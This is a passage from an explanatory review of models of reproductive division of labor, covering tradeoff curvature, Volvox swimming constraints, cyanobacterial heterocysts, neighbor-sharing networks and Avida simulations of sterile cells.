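| vmax | Sterile share | Fecundity of the others | Best group | All generalists | Half sterile, half full reproducers |
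|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 0.58 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.300 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.71 | 0.398 | 0.385 | 0.375 |
| 1.75 | 42% | 0.87 | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

At vmax = 1.5, a full split into germ and soma does worse than a group of generalists, yet a group with a quarter of its cells sterile does better than both. Someone who compared only the two extremes would wrongly conclude that division of labor gives no advantage.

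But the bonus has to be substantial. On a straight line any initial cost is enough, but on this curve the cost must use up at least a quarter of a sterile cell's viability. Small groups need an even larger bonus. When one cell of a pair becomes sterile, the other has to reproduce much more to restore the balance, which pushes it onto the steep part of the curve. A pair gains from a sterile member only when vmax exceeds about 1.52, compared with about 1.40 for a group of four and 1.34 for a group of 32.

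This is consistent with the rule that concave tradeoffs favor generalists, because chords that start at the sterile cell may lie above the curve, in which case the whole curve isn't concave. Biologists measuring a tradeoff therefore need to measure sterile cells too. If they measured only cells that reproduce at least a little, they would find a concave curve and predict a group of generalists, when the best group might be half sterile.

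Some living algae resemble the intermediate case. In *Astrephomene* and *Pleodorina*, sterile cells live alongside reproductive cells that keep swimming until they start to divide. According to *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity*, 30 of the 32 cells in an *Astrephomene gubernaculifera* colony may be reproductive, as may more than 70 of the 128 cells in a *Pleodorina californica* colony. The sterile share is then about 6% in *A. gubernaculifera* and up to about 45% in *P. californica*, both within the model's range of zero to one half. The counts alone can't show that an initial cost explains these shares.

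The model also predicts that soma must evolve before specialized germ cells. Reproducing cells on a concave curve do best when they all have the same fecundity, so a group can't begin by specializing some of them as germ. Solari, Nedelcu and Michod (2002), in *Fitness and Complexity in Volvocalean Green Algae*, reached the same conclusion by comparing four types of colony: unspecialized, with soma only, with germ only, and with both. As colony size increased, soma alone became advantageous first, and having both became advantageous at larger sizes. Colonies with germ only never did best. This is weaker support than it looks, because they assumed how viability changes with size, using a formula in which it drops sharply at around five cell divisions and a high share of soma postpones the drop to around ten.

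### Weight, drag and stirring

The physics of swimming gives a more direct reason for viability to fall as colonies grow. Michod and colleagues call it the enlargement constraint: a larger colony has larger embryos to carry. Solari and colleagues model a colony's upward speed as

speed = (Nqf − gΔM)/(6πηR).

Here q is the share of cells with flagella, f is the force from each of those cells, and gΔM is the colony's weight in water. The denominator is the drag on a sphere of radius R in water of viscosity η.

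In a colony of N identical cells, every cell must grow about N-fold before it divides. The colony's weight therefore rises as N², while its swimming force rises only as N. Based on the values that Solari and colleagues measured for newly hatched *Chlamydomonas*, one cell can lift about 29 times its own weight in water, so a colony of such cells would begin to sink at about 29 cells. Sterile cells stay small but still provide swimming force, so a colony that is 95% sterile can grow to about 500 cells before it sinks.

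The limit of 29 cells is very close to the 32-cell limit that the flagellation constraint sets, so the appearance of sterile cells above this size doesn't show which explanation is right. In *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation*, which models the costs of turning one cell type into another, the smallest organism that evolves permanently sterile cells is typically of similar size, with 32 to 64 cells.

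Solari and colleagues tested their model by filming nine species and three *V. carteri* mutants as they swam, then removing their flagella and filming the colonies as they sank. The force per swimming cell fell with the number of cells in the colony, N, as N^−0.21, whereas the simple model assumes it is constant. A cell in a 2,000-cell colony therefore delivers only about 40% of the force of a cell in a 32-cell colony, so large colonies need even more soma. With the measured values, the model predicts that a spherical colony can stay afloat with up to about 130,000 cells. The largest known species have about 50,000.

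One mutant that comes close to a direct test forms colonies of about 560 cells, all of which swim first and reproduce later. These colonies are far larger than those of any natural species without soma. The cells stop swimming when they begin to reproduce, and Solari and colleagues calculate that the colony would be too heavy to stay up even if its cells kept swimming.

Even normal *V. carteri* colonies stop swimming once their daughter colonies have formed inside them. They can spend about a day in this state, so a colony can evidently survive some sinking. The daughters can also shorten this period by hatching early. When Solari and colleagues kept colonies in the dark for five hours, most of the daughters did so, and they were smaller and faster than usual. *Volvox aureus* and *Volvox rousseletii*, whose reproductive cells start small and grow between divisions, kept swimming until their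 daughters hatched.

Drag can also favor specialized germ cells. A reproductive cell without flagella can sit inside the colony, which reduces drag by making the sphere smaller, but it contributes no swimming force. In the model, the reduced drag outweighs the lost force when there are many somatic cells, but not when there are few. This fits the prediction that germ cells specialize after soma has evolved.

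Somatic cells also help germ cells grow. A large colony uses up the nutrients in the water around it faster than diffusion can replace them, and the beating flagella bring in fresh water. Solari and colleagues measured this effect in *V. carteri*. In normal colonies, germ cells grew by about 13 micrometers in diameter over seven hours. When the researchers removed the flagella and used a chemical to stop them from regrowing, germ cells in still water grew about 4 micrometers less, after accounting for the chemical's own small effect. Bubbling air through the water eliminated this loss. The bonus from soma is therefore larger than swimming measurements suggest. Flagella that help feed germ cells also add to fecundity as well as viability, which blurs the model's distinction between the two.

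### Evidence for the initial cost

Michod and colleagues argue that the initial cost is easier to measure than a whole tradeoff curve. They quote a 2004 review whose authors knew of no study that had worked out the detailed curvature of any life-history tradeoff in a specific organism. As evidence for the cost, they point to *V. carteri* mutants whose somatic cells go on to reproduce. In Solari and colleagues' swimming study, the force per cell was about 8 × 10⁻⁸ dynes in normal colonies, 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the mutant *regA*, and 3 × 10⁻⁸ in the 560-cell mutant. Michod and colleagues, citing an earlier draft of that study, describe the mutants' force as about half and a quarter of normal, but the published figures give 63% and 38%.

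In the mutants, cells that reproduce contribute less to swimming, but this doesn't establish that the curve is convex, because a straight tradeoff with no initial cost would also reduce the swimming force. To detect an initial cost, researchers would need to find a large loss of viability in cells that barely reproduce, but these mutant cells produce whole daughter colonies.

The other half of the theory, that the curve is concave in single cells and small groups, has less evidence. Michod and colleagues infer it partly from the absence of specialists in small groups, which is also what the theory is meant to explain. Their other reason is that diminishing returns seem natural in a small group. Michod (2008), in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality*, presents the shift from concave to convex with increasing group size as a prediction. Doulcier and colleagues list it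 among the model's assumptions, and add that tradeoffs are hard to demonstrate, let alone quantify.

### Chemistry that cannot share a cell

A tradeoff can also be convex because one job interferes with the other. For example, many cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, use an enzyme called nitrogenase to turn nitrogen gas into a usable form. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, and even low concentrations of oxygen permanently disable nitrogenase, as *The effect of oxygen concentration and temperature on nitrogenase activity* describes.

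Suppose a cell puts a share x of its effort into photosynthesis and the rest into fixing nitrogen, and the oxygen from photosynthesis disables a share x of its nitrogenase. Its nitrogen output is then (1 − x)² times that of a cell that only fixes nitrogen. A cell that splits its effort evenly fixes a quarter as much nitrogen as this specialist, rather than half, so the curve is convex. Real nitrogenase is probably more sensitive to oxygen than this, which would make the curve more convex.

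The nitrogen-fixing heterocysts of *Anabaena* avoid the problem because they have a thick wall and do not carry out oxygen-producing photosynthesis. Their neighbors supply them with carbon compounds in return. *Advantages of the division of labour for the long-term population dynamics* describes other cyanobacteria that do the two jobs at different times, following the cycle of day and night. If a cell could store what it needed and switch without loss, spending half its time on each job would give the same average output per cell as two specialists. Its tradeoff, averaged over the day, would be a straight line, and specialists would have no advantage. Incompatible chemistry therefore favors specialists only if something makes alternating less productive, such as losses during switching or a need for both products at once.

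The evolutionary history of cyanobacteria is consistent with a role for this conflict. In *The Order of Trait Emergence in the Evolution of Cyanobacterial Multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Landan and colleagues (2020) mapped 21 traits onto a family tree of 199 species. They infer that nitrogen fixation emerged with the first filaments and that specialized cells came later, and they conclude that nitrogen fixation was the main driver of multicellularity in this group. Their method assumes that each trait evolved once and that some lineages then lost it, whereas other researchers have inferred several origins. The shape of a tradeoff also can't be inferred from the order of events, and they did not measure one.

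The conflict over oxygen also doesn't explain why heterocysts are sterile, since it involves photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation, not survival and reproduction. One explanation is that the thick wall physically prevents the cell from dividing. *Differences in Cell Division Rates Drive the Evolution of Terminal Differentiation* offers another. In its model, building the wall slows division, and when one cell type divides slowly enough, the organism does best if that type doesn't divide at all. Selection would then favor sterility even if a heterocyst were physically able to divide.

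As in *Volvox*, the two cell types are far from equal in number, unlike in the basic model. When usable nitrogen runs out, most heterocyst-forming species turn only 5 to 10% of their cells into heterocysts, according to *Dinitrogen Fixation Is Restricted to the Terminal Heterocysts in the Invasive Cyanobacterium*. The share depends on how much nitrogen one heterocyst can supply and how much its neighbors need.

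## When specialists win without a convex tradeoff

In the basic model, each member's contribution benefits the whole group equally. If members instead help mainly their neighbors, as heterocysts do, specialists can beat generalists even on a straight or concave tradeoff curve.

### Three routes to division of labor

Claus Rueffler, Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner (2012), in *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor*, developed a general theory of when the parts of a group or body should specialize. Cooper and colleagues applied their method to survival and reproduction. Suppose every member puts the same share of its effort, e, into survival, and e has the value that works best when all members are the same. Now let some members, the future helpers, change their effort by a small amount x, and let the others, the future reproducers, change theirs by y. Group fitness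 changes by approximately

Wₕx + Wᵣy + ½Wₕₕx² + ½Wᵣᵣy² + Wₕᵣxy.

Each W with a subscript is a constant, a partial derivative of group fitness at the starting point. If some choice of x and y makes the sum positive, the uniform group is not the best one. This can happen in three ways:

- **Members already differ.** Wₕx and Wᵣy are the immediate effects of a change by helpers or by reproducers. For interchangeable members, both are zero at the best uniform effort. They are not zero if some members can add more to survival than others for the same loss of offspring. The group then gains as soon as those members help more and the rest help less, whether returns accelerate or diminish.
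- **Returns accelerate.** ½Wₕₕx² and ½Wᵣᵣy² show whether one class can gain by changing alone. Accelerating returns can make these terms positive, but they have to outweigh a loss. A member that helps more has fewer offspring, so it makes less use of whatever viability it keeps.
- **Opposite changes reinforce each other.** Wₕᵣxy shows how a change in one class affects the value of a change in the other. Helpers raise their effort and reproducers lower theirs, so xy is negative, and the term is positive when Wₕᵣ is negative too. This happens when extra help is worth more to members that reproduce more.

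Rueffler and colleagues called the last effect synergy, and Cooper and colleagues call it reciprocal specialization. *Division of Labour*, a commentary on the later paper, describes it as helpers losing fitness in a way that disproportionately benefits reproducers.

The routes can overlap, even in the basic model. For example, two cells might pool everything, have the yields v = e^a and b = (1 − e)^a used earlier, and both start at e = 0.5. If only the helper changes its e, by x, the fractional change in the pair's fitness is about a(a − 2)x². If both cells change e by x in opposite directions, it is about 4a(a − 1)x².

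| Exponent a | Only the helper changes | Both cells move apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.99x² | −0.36x² |
| 1 | −x² | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.75x² | +3x² |
| 2 | 0 | +8x² |
| 3 | +3x² | +24x² |

When the exponent a is between 1 and 2, the tradeoff is convex, but a small change by one cell alone still lowers fitness. The pair gains only if both cells change. When the tradeoff is linear (a = 1), the two cells' separate losses total 2x² and synergy adds 2x², so specialists and generalists tie in the basic model. Any slight increase in synergy would make specialists fitter.

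Rueffler and colleagues also identified the possible loss of group members as a reason to keep generalists. Suppose two cells on the line v = 1 − b each have a 10% chance of dying before they contribute anything. Opposite specialists score 1 if both survive and 0 otherwise, so they average 0.81. Two generalists also score 1 if both survive, but a lone survivor still scores 0.25, which raises their average to about 0.86.

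### Sharing only with neighbors

Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020), in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, modeled groups of genetically identical cells that share only with their neighbors. The cells can share viability but not fecundity. Yanni and colleagues give the example of a cell that has to double its length before it divides. Two cells can't each grow by half and then combine the results. (In a further calculation both products can be shared, and specialists can still win on concave curves if the sharing is unequal enough.)

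Each cell divides a fraction β of the viability it produces equally among itself and its neighbors, and keeps the rest. Yanni and colleagues call β the interaction strength. Group fitness is the sum, over all cells, of each cell's fecundity times the viability it ends up with. If every cell neighbors every other and β = 1, each of the N cells ends up with viability V/N. Group fitness is then VB/N, which is the basic model's W = VB divided by the constant N.

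The simplest exception is a ring of four cells with β = 1, where each cell keeps a third of its viability and gives a third to each of its two neighbors. With linear returns, a generalist produces 0.5 viability and 0.5 fecundity. It receives as much viability as it gives away, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the four generalists score 1. If helpers and reproducers alternate around the ring instead, each reproducer has a fecundity of 1 and receives a third of a unit of viability from each of two helpers. It contributes 2/3, so the group's two reproducers bring its score to 4/3.

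Total viability and total fecundity are each 2 in both groups, so the improvement comes entirely from how viability is distributed among the members. A helper has no offspring, so any viability it keeps adds nothing to the group's fitness.

| Two helpers and two reproducers | Helpers' viability that reaches reproducers | Group fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell shares with every other | 1/2 | 1 |
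| Ring, helpers and reproducers alternate | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Ring, the two helpers side by side | 1/3 | 0.67 |

The alternating ring does best because none of its helpers' output goes to other helpers. This can make up for diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.9, four generalists together produce 2.14 units of viability and 2.14 of fecundity, while the specialists still produce 2 of each. But the specialists score 1.33, compared with 1.15 for the generalists.

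Yanni and colleagues calculated the exponent above which identical generalists are no longer the best arrangement. It is 1/β in a fully connected group and 3/(4β) in a ring. It is 3/(5β) in a group of ten cells split into two sets of five, where each cell is linked to every cell in the other set and to none in its own.

| Interaction strength β | Fully connected | Ring | Two linked sets of five |
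|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 |

So specialists can win with diminishing returns in a ring only if β is above 0.75. With weaker sharing, they need accelerating returns even in a ring.

The thresholds apply to small departures from the generalist strategy, and full specialists may start to outperform generalists at a different exponent. In a ring with β = 1, they do so at about 0.79. Between 0.75 and 0.79, a group does best when its members specialize only partly. In a fully connected group with β = 0.5, full specialists outperform generalists once the exponent passes 1.5, but small steps towards specialization don't help until it reaches 2. A population that evolves in small steps could therefore remain generalist even when full specialists would do better.

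Yanni and colleagues also simulated 1,000 groups of ten cells for 1,000 generations. In these networks, selection generally made cells highly specialized once the exponent passed the threshold. The results were similar when β started at zero and evolved along with the cells' roles.

To see how common the effect might be, Yanni and colleagues linked pairs of cells at random and searched numerically for the best division of effort in each network. Many of the networks did best with full specialists at some exponents below 1. Generalists did best at every exponent below 1 only in networks with almost no links or almost all possible links. Specialization arose most easily in networks with few links, and the researchers conjecture that the ideal number of links for specialization is just enough to connect all the cells.

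Having few links helps mainly because it makes it easier to surround reproducers with helpers, but it is not essential. The two linked sets of five have 25 links and a lower threshold than a ring of the same size, which has 10. With β = 1, a helper in the linked sets keeps only a sixth of its viability, compared with a third in the ring, and gives none to other helpers.

Chains and branching trees are common among simple organisms because they form whenever cells divide without separating. Fossils of red algae from 1.2 billion years ago show such filaments. Yanni and colleagues point out that in every lineage that evolved complex multicellular bodies, except animals, cells stay attached through permanent bonds. This makes the model relevant to the early history of those lineages, but we can't tell from body shape alone whether neighboring cells shared resources, as the model assumes, or whether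 their tradeoffs were concave.

### Why the ring works

Cooper and colleagues replied that these results combine two mechanisms, one in rings and one in branching groups, and that both still depend on an efficiency gain for the group. They measure sharing by λ, the fraction of its viability that a cell gives away. In Yanni and colleagues' ring, a cell gives away 2β/3 of its viability, so λ can't exceed two thirds.

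Take a ring with an even number of cells, alternating future helpers and reproducers, and linear returns. All cells start at e = 0.5. When the helpers change their effort by x and the reproducers by y, the fitness of each helper and reproducer pair changes by

−(1 − λ)(x² + y²) − 2λxy.

If only one class changes, xy is zero and the group loses. If the two classes move apart by x each, the change is 2(2λ − 1)x². This is positive when λ is above one half, so specialists win if cells give away more viability than they keep. For the four-cell ring with λ = 2/3, the formula gives these scores:

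| | Other two cells stay generalists | Other two cells become full reproducers |
|---|---|---|
| Two cells stay generalists | 1 | 0.83 |
| Two cells become full helpers | 0.83 | 1.33 |

Going halfway to full specialization, with efforts of 0.75 and 0.25, raises the score from 1 to 1.08. Going all the way raises it to 1.33, so doubling the degree of specialization quadruples the gain. The group's returns on specialization accelerate even though each cell's returns are linear. Cooper and colleagues prove that reciprocal specialization evolves only where the group's returns accelerate.

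Diminishing returns raise the amount of sharing a ring needs. If fecundity is linear in effort and viability rises as e^a, the fraction that cells share, λ, must be above ½ + (1 − a)/(4a). This threshold is 0.53 when a = 0.9 and 0.75 when a = 0.5. It reaches 1 when a = ⅓, and for smaller a, small steps towards specialization fail even if cells give away everything.

If every cell in a group has d neighbors, the condition at linear returns is λμ > d. Here μ measures how well the group splits into two classes with links mainly between them. For any assignment of numbers to the cells, we can divide the sum of the squared differences across all links by the sum of the squared numbers. μ is the largest result that any assignment can give. In a four-cell ring, the best assignment alternates 1 and −1. Each of the four links contributes 4, so μ = 16/4 = 4, and the condition is 4λ > 2, or λ > 1/2.

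When a group's cells can be divided into two classes so that no two neighbors share a class, as in a square grid or a cubic lattice, μ is 2d and λ only has to exceed one half. Odd rings can't be divided this way, so the threshold for λ is higher, at two thirds in a ring of three and about 0.55 in a ring of five.

### Members that differ from the start

In a branching group, some cells have more neighbors than others, and this alone is enough to favor specialization. Cooper and colleagues analyze a closed network in the shape of a dodecahedron, with 20 node cells at the corners, each with three neighbors, and 30 edge cells between them, each with two.

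Suppose each cell produces one unit of viability and divides a fraction λ of it equally among its neighbors. A node receives λ/2 from each of three edge cells, so it ends up with 1 + λ/2 units. An edge cell receives λ/3 from each of two nodes and ends up with 1 − λ/3. With λ = 0.6, nodes have 1.3 units and edge cells 0.8.

Extra fecundity is therefore worth more in a node, where offspring benefit from the higher viability. The group gains if nodes reproduce more and edge cells help more. This gain occurs for any λ above zero, and Cooper and colleagues show that it occurs in general when cells have different numbers of neighbors. It doesn't require accelerating returns, because the uniform strategy is no longer the best starting point for each cell.

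Cells can also differ in their abilities, which Tverskoi, Makarenkov and Aleskerov (2018) studied in *Modeling functional specialization of a cell colony*. For example, in the basic model with linear returns, cell A might produce up to 2 units of viability or 1 of fecundity, and cell B up to 1 of viability or 2 of fecundity. The pair scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 if both cells divide their effort evenly, 2 × 2 = 4 if each specializes in its strength, and 1 × 1 = 1 if each specializes in its weakness.

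Differences between cells can favor division of labor even when the tradeoff is concave, but they may not favor complete specialization. If the yields in this example rise as the square root of effort, full specialists score 4, less than the 4.5 for an even split. The best pair scores 5, with cell A putting 80% of its effort into survival and cell B putting in 20%.

A limit on resources can change how many members take each role. Suppose ten identical cells on a convex curve, with vmax = bmax = 1, can obtain only enough nutrients for a total fecundity of 2. Their best option is then eight helpers and two reproducers, which score 8 × 2 = 16, instead of the usual optimum of five of each. Such limits might help explain why reproductive cells are so rare in *Volvox*, where the basic model predicts equal numbers.

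Cooper and colleagues note that pre-existing differences are probably less important within a clonal group than between species. Cells descended from one cell are often nearly identical unless their surroundings differ. Partners in a symbiosis usually start with different abilities, so they can gain from dividing labor without accelerating returns.

### Groups that share with everyone

Yanni and colleagues found that specialists win in fully connected groups only if returns accelerate. Cooper and colleagues disagree, because their model lets helpers give away more. In a well-mixed group of n cells with linear returns, specialists win if λ is above (n − 1)/n. At this value, a cell keeps 1/n of its viability and every other member also receives 1/n, as in the basic model. Above it, the average groupmate gets more of a cell's viability than the cell itself keeps. This can't happen in Yanni and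 colleagues' model, where a cell always keeps at least as much as it gives to any one neighbor.

Some organisms may meet the stricter condition. Cooper and colleagues suggest that reproducing cells in cyanobacteria may absorb more of the nitrogen that heterocysts fix than the heterocysts do, because growth and division require so much of it. In two other cases, λ is 1. The stalk of the slime mold *Dictyostelium* helps other cells disperse but does nothing for the cells that form it, and some *Salmonella* cells sacrifice themselves during an infection in a way that benefits the rest.

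But the advantage is small in large groups. If helpers give everything away and returns are linear, an even mix of specialists in a group of n scores n/(n − 1) times as much as generalists, which is a third more in a group of four and only 1% more in a group of 100. In a large well-mixed group, a slight concavity in the tradeoff would cancel the gain.

Reciprocal specialization also can't occur if all members have the same viability. A *Volvox* colony floats or sinks as a whole, so its somatic cells can't direct their swimming effort towards the reproductive cells. Cooper and colleagues find that specialization in such groups requires accelerating returns or pre-existing differences between members. So the original curvature argument still holds for the swimming tradeoff in *Volvox* if the cells start out alike.

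The models of Cooper and colleagues, Yanni and colleagues, and Michod also assume that a helper produces the same amount however little viability it keeps. In the four-cell ring, a helper keeps a third of its output, and that third adds nothing to group fitness. A real helper has to stay alive to keep helping, so some of this viability may be useful. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a helper with low viability would probably produce less over the life of the group, which could reduce the benefits of both reciprocal specialization and pre-existing differences.

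### Who takes which role

The alternating ring works only if each cell takes the opposite role from its neighbors. Cooper and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting each cell become a helper or a reproducer at random, as the cells of some microbes do. They found that division of labor could then evolve only with accelerating returns, whatever the group's structure.

In the four-cell ring with linear returns and λ = 2/3, generalists score 1. If each cell has an equal chance of taking either role, full specialists average 0.67, because some rings have too many cells of one type and others have helpers side by side. Even a mechanism that always produced two helpers and two reproducers but placed them at random would average only 0.89.

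The average for any network is easy to calculate when returns are linear. If cells choose their survival effort independently, with mean m and variance σ², average fitness per cell is

m(1 − m) − (1 − λ)σ².

The formula no longer depends on the network's structure, because a cell's role is now independent of its neighbors' roles. Variation between cells reduces fitness unless λ is 1, when it has no effect.

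Strongly accelerating returns can make up for the lack of coordination. With an exponent of 2, the four generalists score 0.25, while randomly assigned specialists average 0.67. In this ring, full specialists beat generalists when the exponent is above about 1.29 if roles are random, or about 0.79 if roles alternate perfectly.

Coordination doesn't have to be perfect. Yanni and colleagues give an approximation for large networks with linear returns, β = 1, z neighbors per cell and equal numbers of the two specialists. Specialists win if the share of reproducers' neighbors that are helpers is greater than

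½ + 1/(2z).

This is 75% for cells with two neighbors and 62.5% for cells with four. Random placement gives about 50%, so even the network with four neighbors per cell needs some way of arranging roles.

The need for coordination is a problem for the idea that group structure explains how division of labor began. In filamentous cyanobacteria, chemical signals determine which cells become heterocysts, but such signals would have to exist before the division of labor or evolve along with it. Cooper and colleagues think accelerating returns more likely came first in these bacteria, because photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation interfere with each other. Coordination could have evolved later and made the division of labor more efficient.

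Cooper and colleagues don't rule out an early role for group structure. Cells might have used an existing cue, such as the local concentration of a nutrient or the number of neighbors. This seems most plausible in branching groups, where the number of neighbors also makes one role more valuable than the other. It is still unclear whether early multicellular organisms could detect and use such cues. Cooper and colleagues suggest reconstructing the traits of ancestral species to find out whether coordination came before division of labor.

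### The corrected rule

These results also affect what biologists need to measure. Cooper and colleagues propose experiments with microbes in which researchers can alter how much helpers cooperate and how much reproducers reproduce. To detect accelerating returns, researchers would vary each behavior separately over at least three levels, because two levels can't show whether returns accelerate. If the same change in cooperation affects group fitness differently depending on which type of cell makes it, the two types differed from the start.

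Detecting reciprocal specialization requires testing every combination of the two behaviors. In the ring with λ = 2/3, for example, an experimenter who altered only the helpers, or only the reproducers, would see fitness fall from 1 to 0.83 and might conclude that specialization has no advantage. Altering both raises fitness to 1.33.

Specialists can therefore win without a convex tradeoff. If members start out interchangeable, specialization pays only if group fitness accelerates as they move away from their best common strategy in opposite directions. This can happen under a convex individual tradeoff if members pool enough of what they make. It can also happen under a straight or mildly concave tradeoff if helpers direct enough of their output to reproducers and something coordinates the roles. Members that already differ can gain from taking different roles even without this acceleration.

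## Simulated evolution of sterile cells

Most of the models described so far start with a tradeoff curve or a sharing rule and calculate which group does best. Researchers can instead specify only the burden of each kind of work, let a population evolve on a computer, and see whether its members specialize. These burdens still create a tradeoff, but researchers don't have to choose its shape in advance.

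Several of these experiments use Avida, where the organisms are computer programs that copy themselves. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes an Avida genome as a circular list of instructions that can mutate randomly during copying. Organisms earn resources by performing logic functions, such as NOT and AND, on numbers they receive. In a more recent Avida study, *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, the AND function requires at least nine instructions in the right order. A new function therefore usually takes many mutations to evolve, and a single mutation can destroy it.

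### Time lost in switching tasks

Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, made Avida organisms lose time whenever they switched tasks. Groups divided labor more when switching took longer. In an experiment of this kind, described in Goldsby's *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (2011), groups of clones collected nine resources, one for each logic function. The first organisms could perform only the NOT function. Performing a function used up to 5% of the available resource, so a group did better by performing several functions than by repeating one. A group that had collected 500 units founded a new group, which replaced an existing one.

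Goldsby made each switch use 0, 25 or 50 processor cycles and ran 50 populations at each setting. A second experiment replaced the logic functions with 25 simple roles, which an organism could fill by setting a number. The table shows the mutual information between members and tasks, which is zero if knowing which member performed a task doesn't help identify the task, and rises as members specialize in different tasks.

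| Cost per switch (cycles) | Nine logic functions | 25 roles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 1.85 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 2.50 |
| 50 | 1.09 | 2.61 |

Groups performed five or six of the logic functions at every cost level, so the increase came from members specializing, not from groups performing more functions. With 25 roles, the difference between the two higher costs was not statistically significant, perhaps because the groups were already close to full specialization. Scores with no cost were above zero partly because members died or reproduced at different points in their routines.

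A switching cost acts much like the initial cost of reproduction. Suppose a member has 200 cycles and each task takes 10. A specialist performs its task 20 times. A member that switches once, which takes 50 cycles, performs 15 tasks, or 7.5 of each kind on average. A straight line between two specialists would allow 10 of each, so the tradeoff is convex. The degree of convexity depends on how often members need to switch, since a member that alternated after every task would complete only four.

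These organisms evolved specialized workers but not sterile ones. Goldsby's software keeps a separate germline genome for each group and uses it to found new groups, so no worker passes its own genome on to a new group. However, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues report that under high switching costs, many workers could no longer perform tasks without other group members.

The model in *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* starts with organisms that perform survival tasks and reproduce at different times. Permanently sterile cell lines evolve from these organisms only if changing from one cell type to another reduces fitness.

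*Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* simulated insect workers that begin a task when the stimulus for it passes a threshold. Initially identical workers evolved into specialists when switching tasks took time. They sometimes also did so when switching took no time and specializing had no other direct benefit, if selection strongly favored having more workers on one task than on another.

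### Work that damages the worker

Sterile cells evolved in simulations reported in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014). Energy metabolism produces reactive oxygen, which can damage DNA. According to the hypothesis, which comes from Michod and Bendich, a multicellular organism can protect its genes by keeping some cells metabolically quiet while others do this "dirty work".

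Each simulated world held 400 organisms of up to 25 cells. At first, all cells were fertile and performed only the function NOT, which was harmless. Each time a cell performed one of the other eight functions, every instruction in its genome had a small chance of mutating. A cell could make itself and all its descendants sterile by executing a particular instruction. When an organism had collected 500 units of resources, the software picked one of its fertile cells at random to found a new organism.

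Goldsby and colleagues ran 30 populations at each of six damage levels. Sterile cells remained rare when work did little or no damage. They were most common when each instruction had a 0.00075 chance of changing every time a cell performed a damaging function. At this level, 72% of cells were sterile, and they did 99% of the damaging work. The average sterile cell performed 64 damaging functions, compared with 0.6 for the average fertile cell. At the two highest levels, the work destroyed the cells that did it, so organisms avoided it and had few sterile cells.

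Damage of this kind produces a convex tradeoff because each additional function reduces the chance of an intact genome by the same proportion, so the chance falls exponentially with work, as viability does in Michod's simulation. The following example uses two cells that must perform 64 damaging functions between them. Each cell's genome has 100 instructions, as in Goldsby's earlier experiments, and the damage level is 0.00075.

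| Arrangement | Chance that the founding cell has an intact genome |
|---|---|
| Each cell performs 32 functions | 9% |
| One cell performs all 64, and both are fertile | 50% |
| One cell performs all 64 and is sterile | 100% |

The actual advantage would be smaller, since many mutations do no harm. But the simulated organisms went through the same stages. In all 30 populations at this damage level, some fertile cells first took on most of the work, and workers became sterile only later. Cells in 29 of the populations used messages from their neighbors to coordinate their work, and those in 12 used their position in the organism.

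In a further experiment, the software applied the damage from a fertile cell's work to whichever fertile cell had suffered least so far. Concentrating the work in one fertile cell therefore no longer protected the others, although making workers sterile still would have. Only 6% of cells became sterile, because the first step towards sterility no longer brought any benefit.

Goldsby and colleagues also disabled the sterility instruction in some cells of the evolved organisms to test whether those cells would take over. The cells spread at first because they could now found new organisms, but they passed on damaged genomes and eventually died out.

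Sterile cells also allowed organisms to perform more damaging functions. When some functions were more damaging than others, 27 of 30 populations evolved sterile cells, and 24 of those 27 performed the most damaging function. Only 3 of 30 did so when cells could not become sterile. But this slowed the organisms with sterile cells more in old age, when they collected resources at 18% of their youthful rate, compared with 40% for organisms that could not evolve sterile cells.

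An organism can also handle harmful work by postponing it. In another of Goldsby's experiments, one of two tasks had a 25% chance of killing the organism each time it was performed. Organisms evolved to perform it at an average age of about 750 cycles, compared with 453 for the safe task. Those in one group performed the safe task, reproduced, did both again, and then repeated the dangerous task until it killed them. They acted like germ cells when young and like soma when old, and this required no sterile members.

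### Jobs that get in each other's way

Gavrilets (2010), in *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity*, simulated colonies of cells that can develop differently depending on their position. One gene increases a cell's viability and reduces its fertility, and another does the opposite. Each colony has two kinds of position, such as an inner and an outer layer. Two other genes can suppress the viability gene in one position and the fertility gene in the other, but suppression reduces fitness. The simulations start with no suppression.

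A simple formula for such a tradeoff is b = x(1 − sy) and v = y(1 − sx), where x and y are the strengths of the fertility and viability genes, from 0 to 1, and s measures how much each gene interferes with the other's job. The value of s alone determines the shape of the tradeoff. When s = 1, the best combinations lie on √v + √b = 1, the strongly convex curve used earlier. When s = 0.5, they lie on a straight line, and when s is lower, the curve is concave.

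Gavrilets's results fit this pattern. Some colonies remained undifferentiated and others became partly specialized. Complete division into germ and soma evolved when the tradeoff was strong, mutations were frequent and suppression reduced fitness only slightly. This could happen within a million generations, or about 5,500 years at two days per generation. But the model starts with two positions and a separate suppressor gene for each, so this excludes the time needed to evolve a way to tell cells apart. Colony size made little difference, unlike in *Volvox* and its relatives. Gavrilets suggests that larger colonies may have stronger differences between positions, which the model doesn't include.

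In Ispolatov, Ackermann and Doebeli's *Division of labour and the evolution of multicellularity* (2011), cells don't need a predetermined position. Each cell makes two products, in amounts x and y, and its rate of reproduction is

xy − c(x³e^(y²) + y³e^(x²)).

The first term is the benefit of having both products, and the rest is the loss from making them. The exponential factors increase the loss from making each product if the same cell also makes the other. Cells that stick together in pairs share their products equally, but each bears the loss from its own production.

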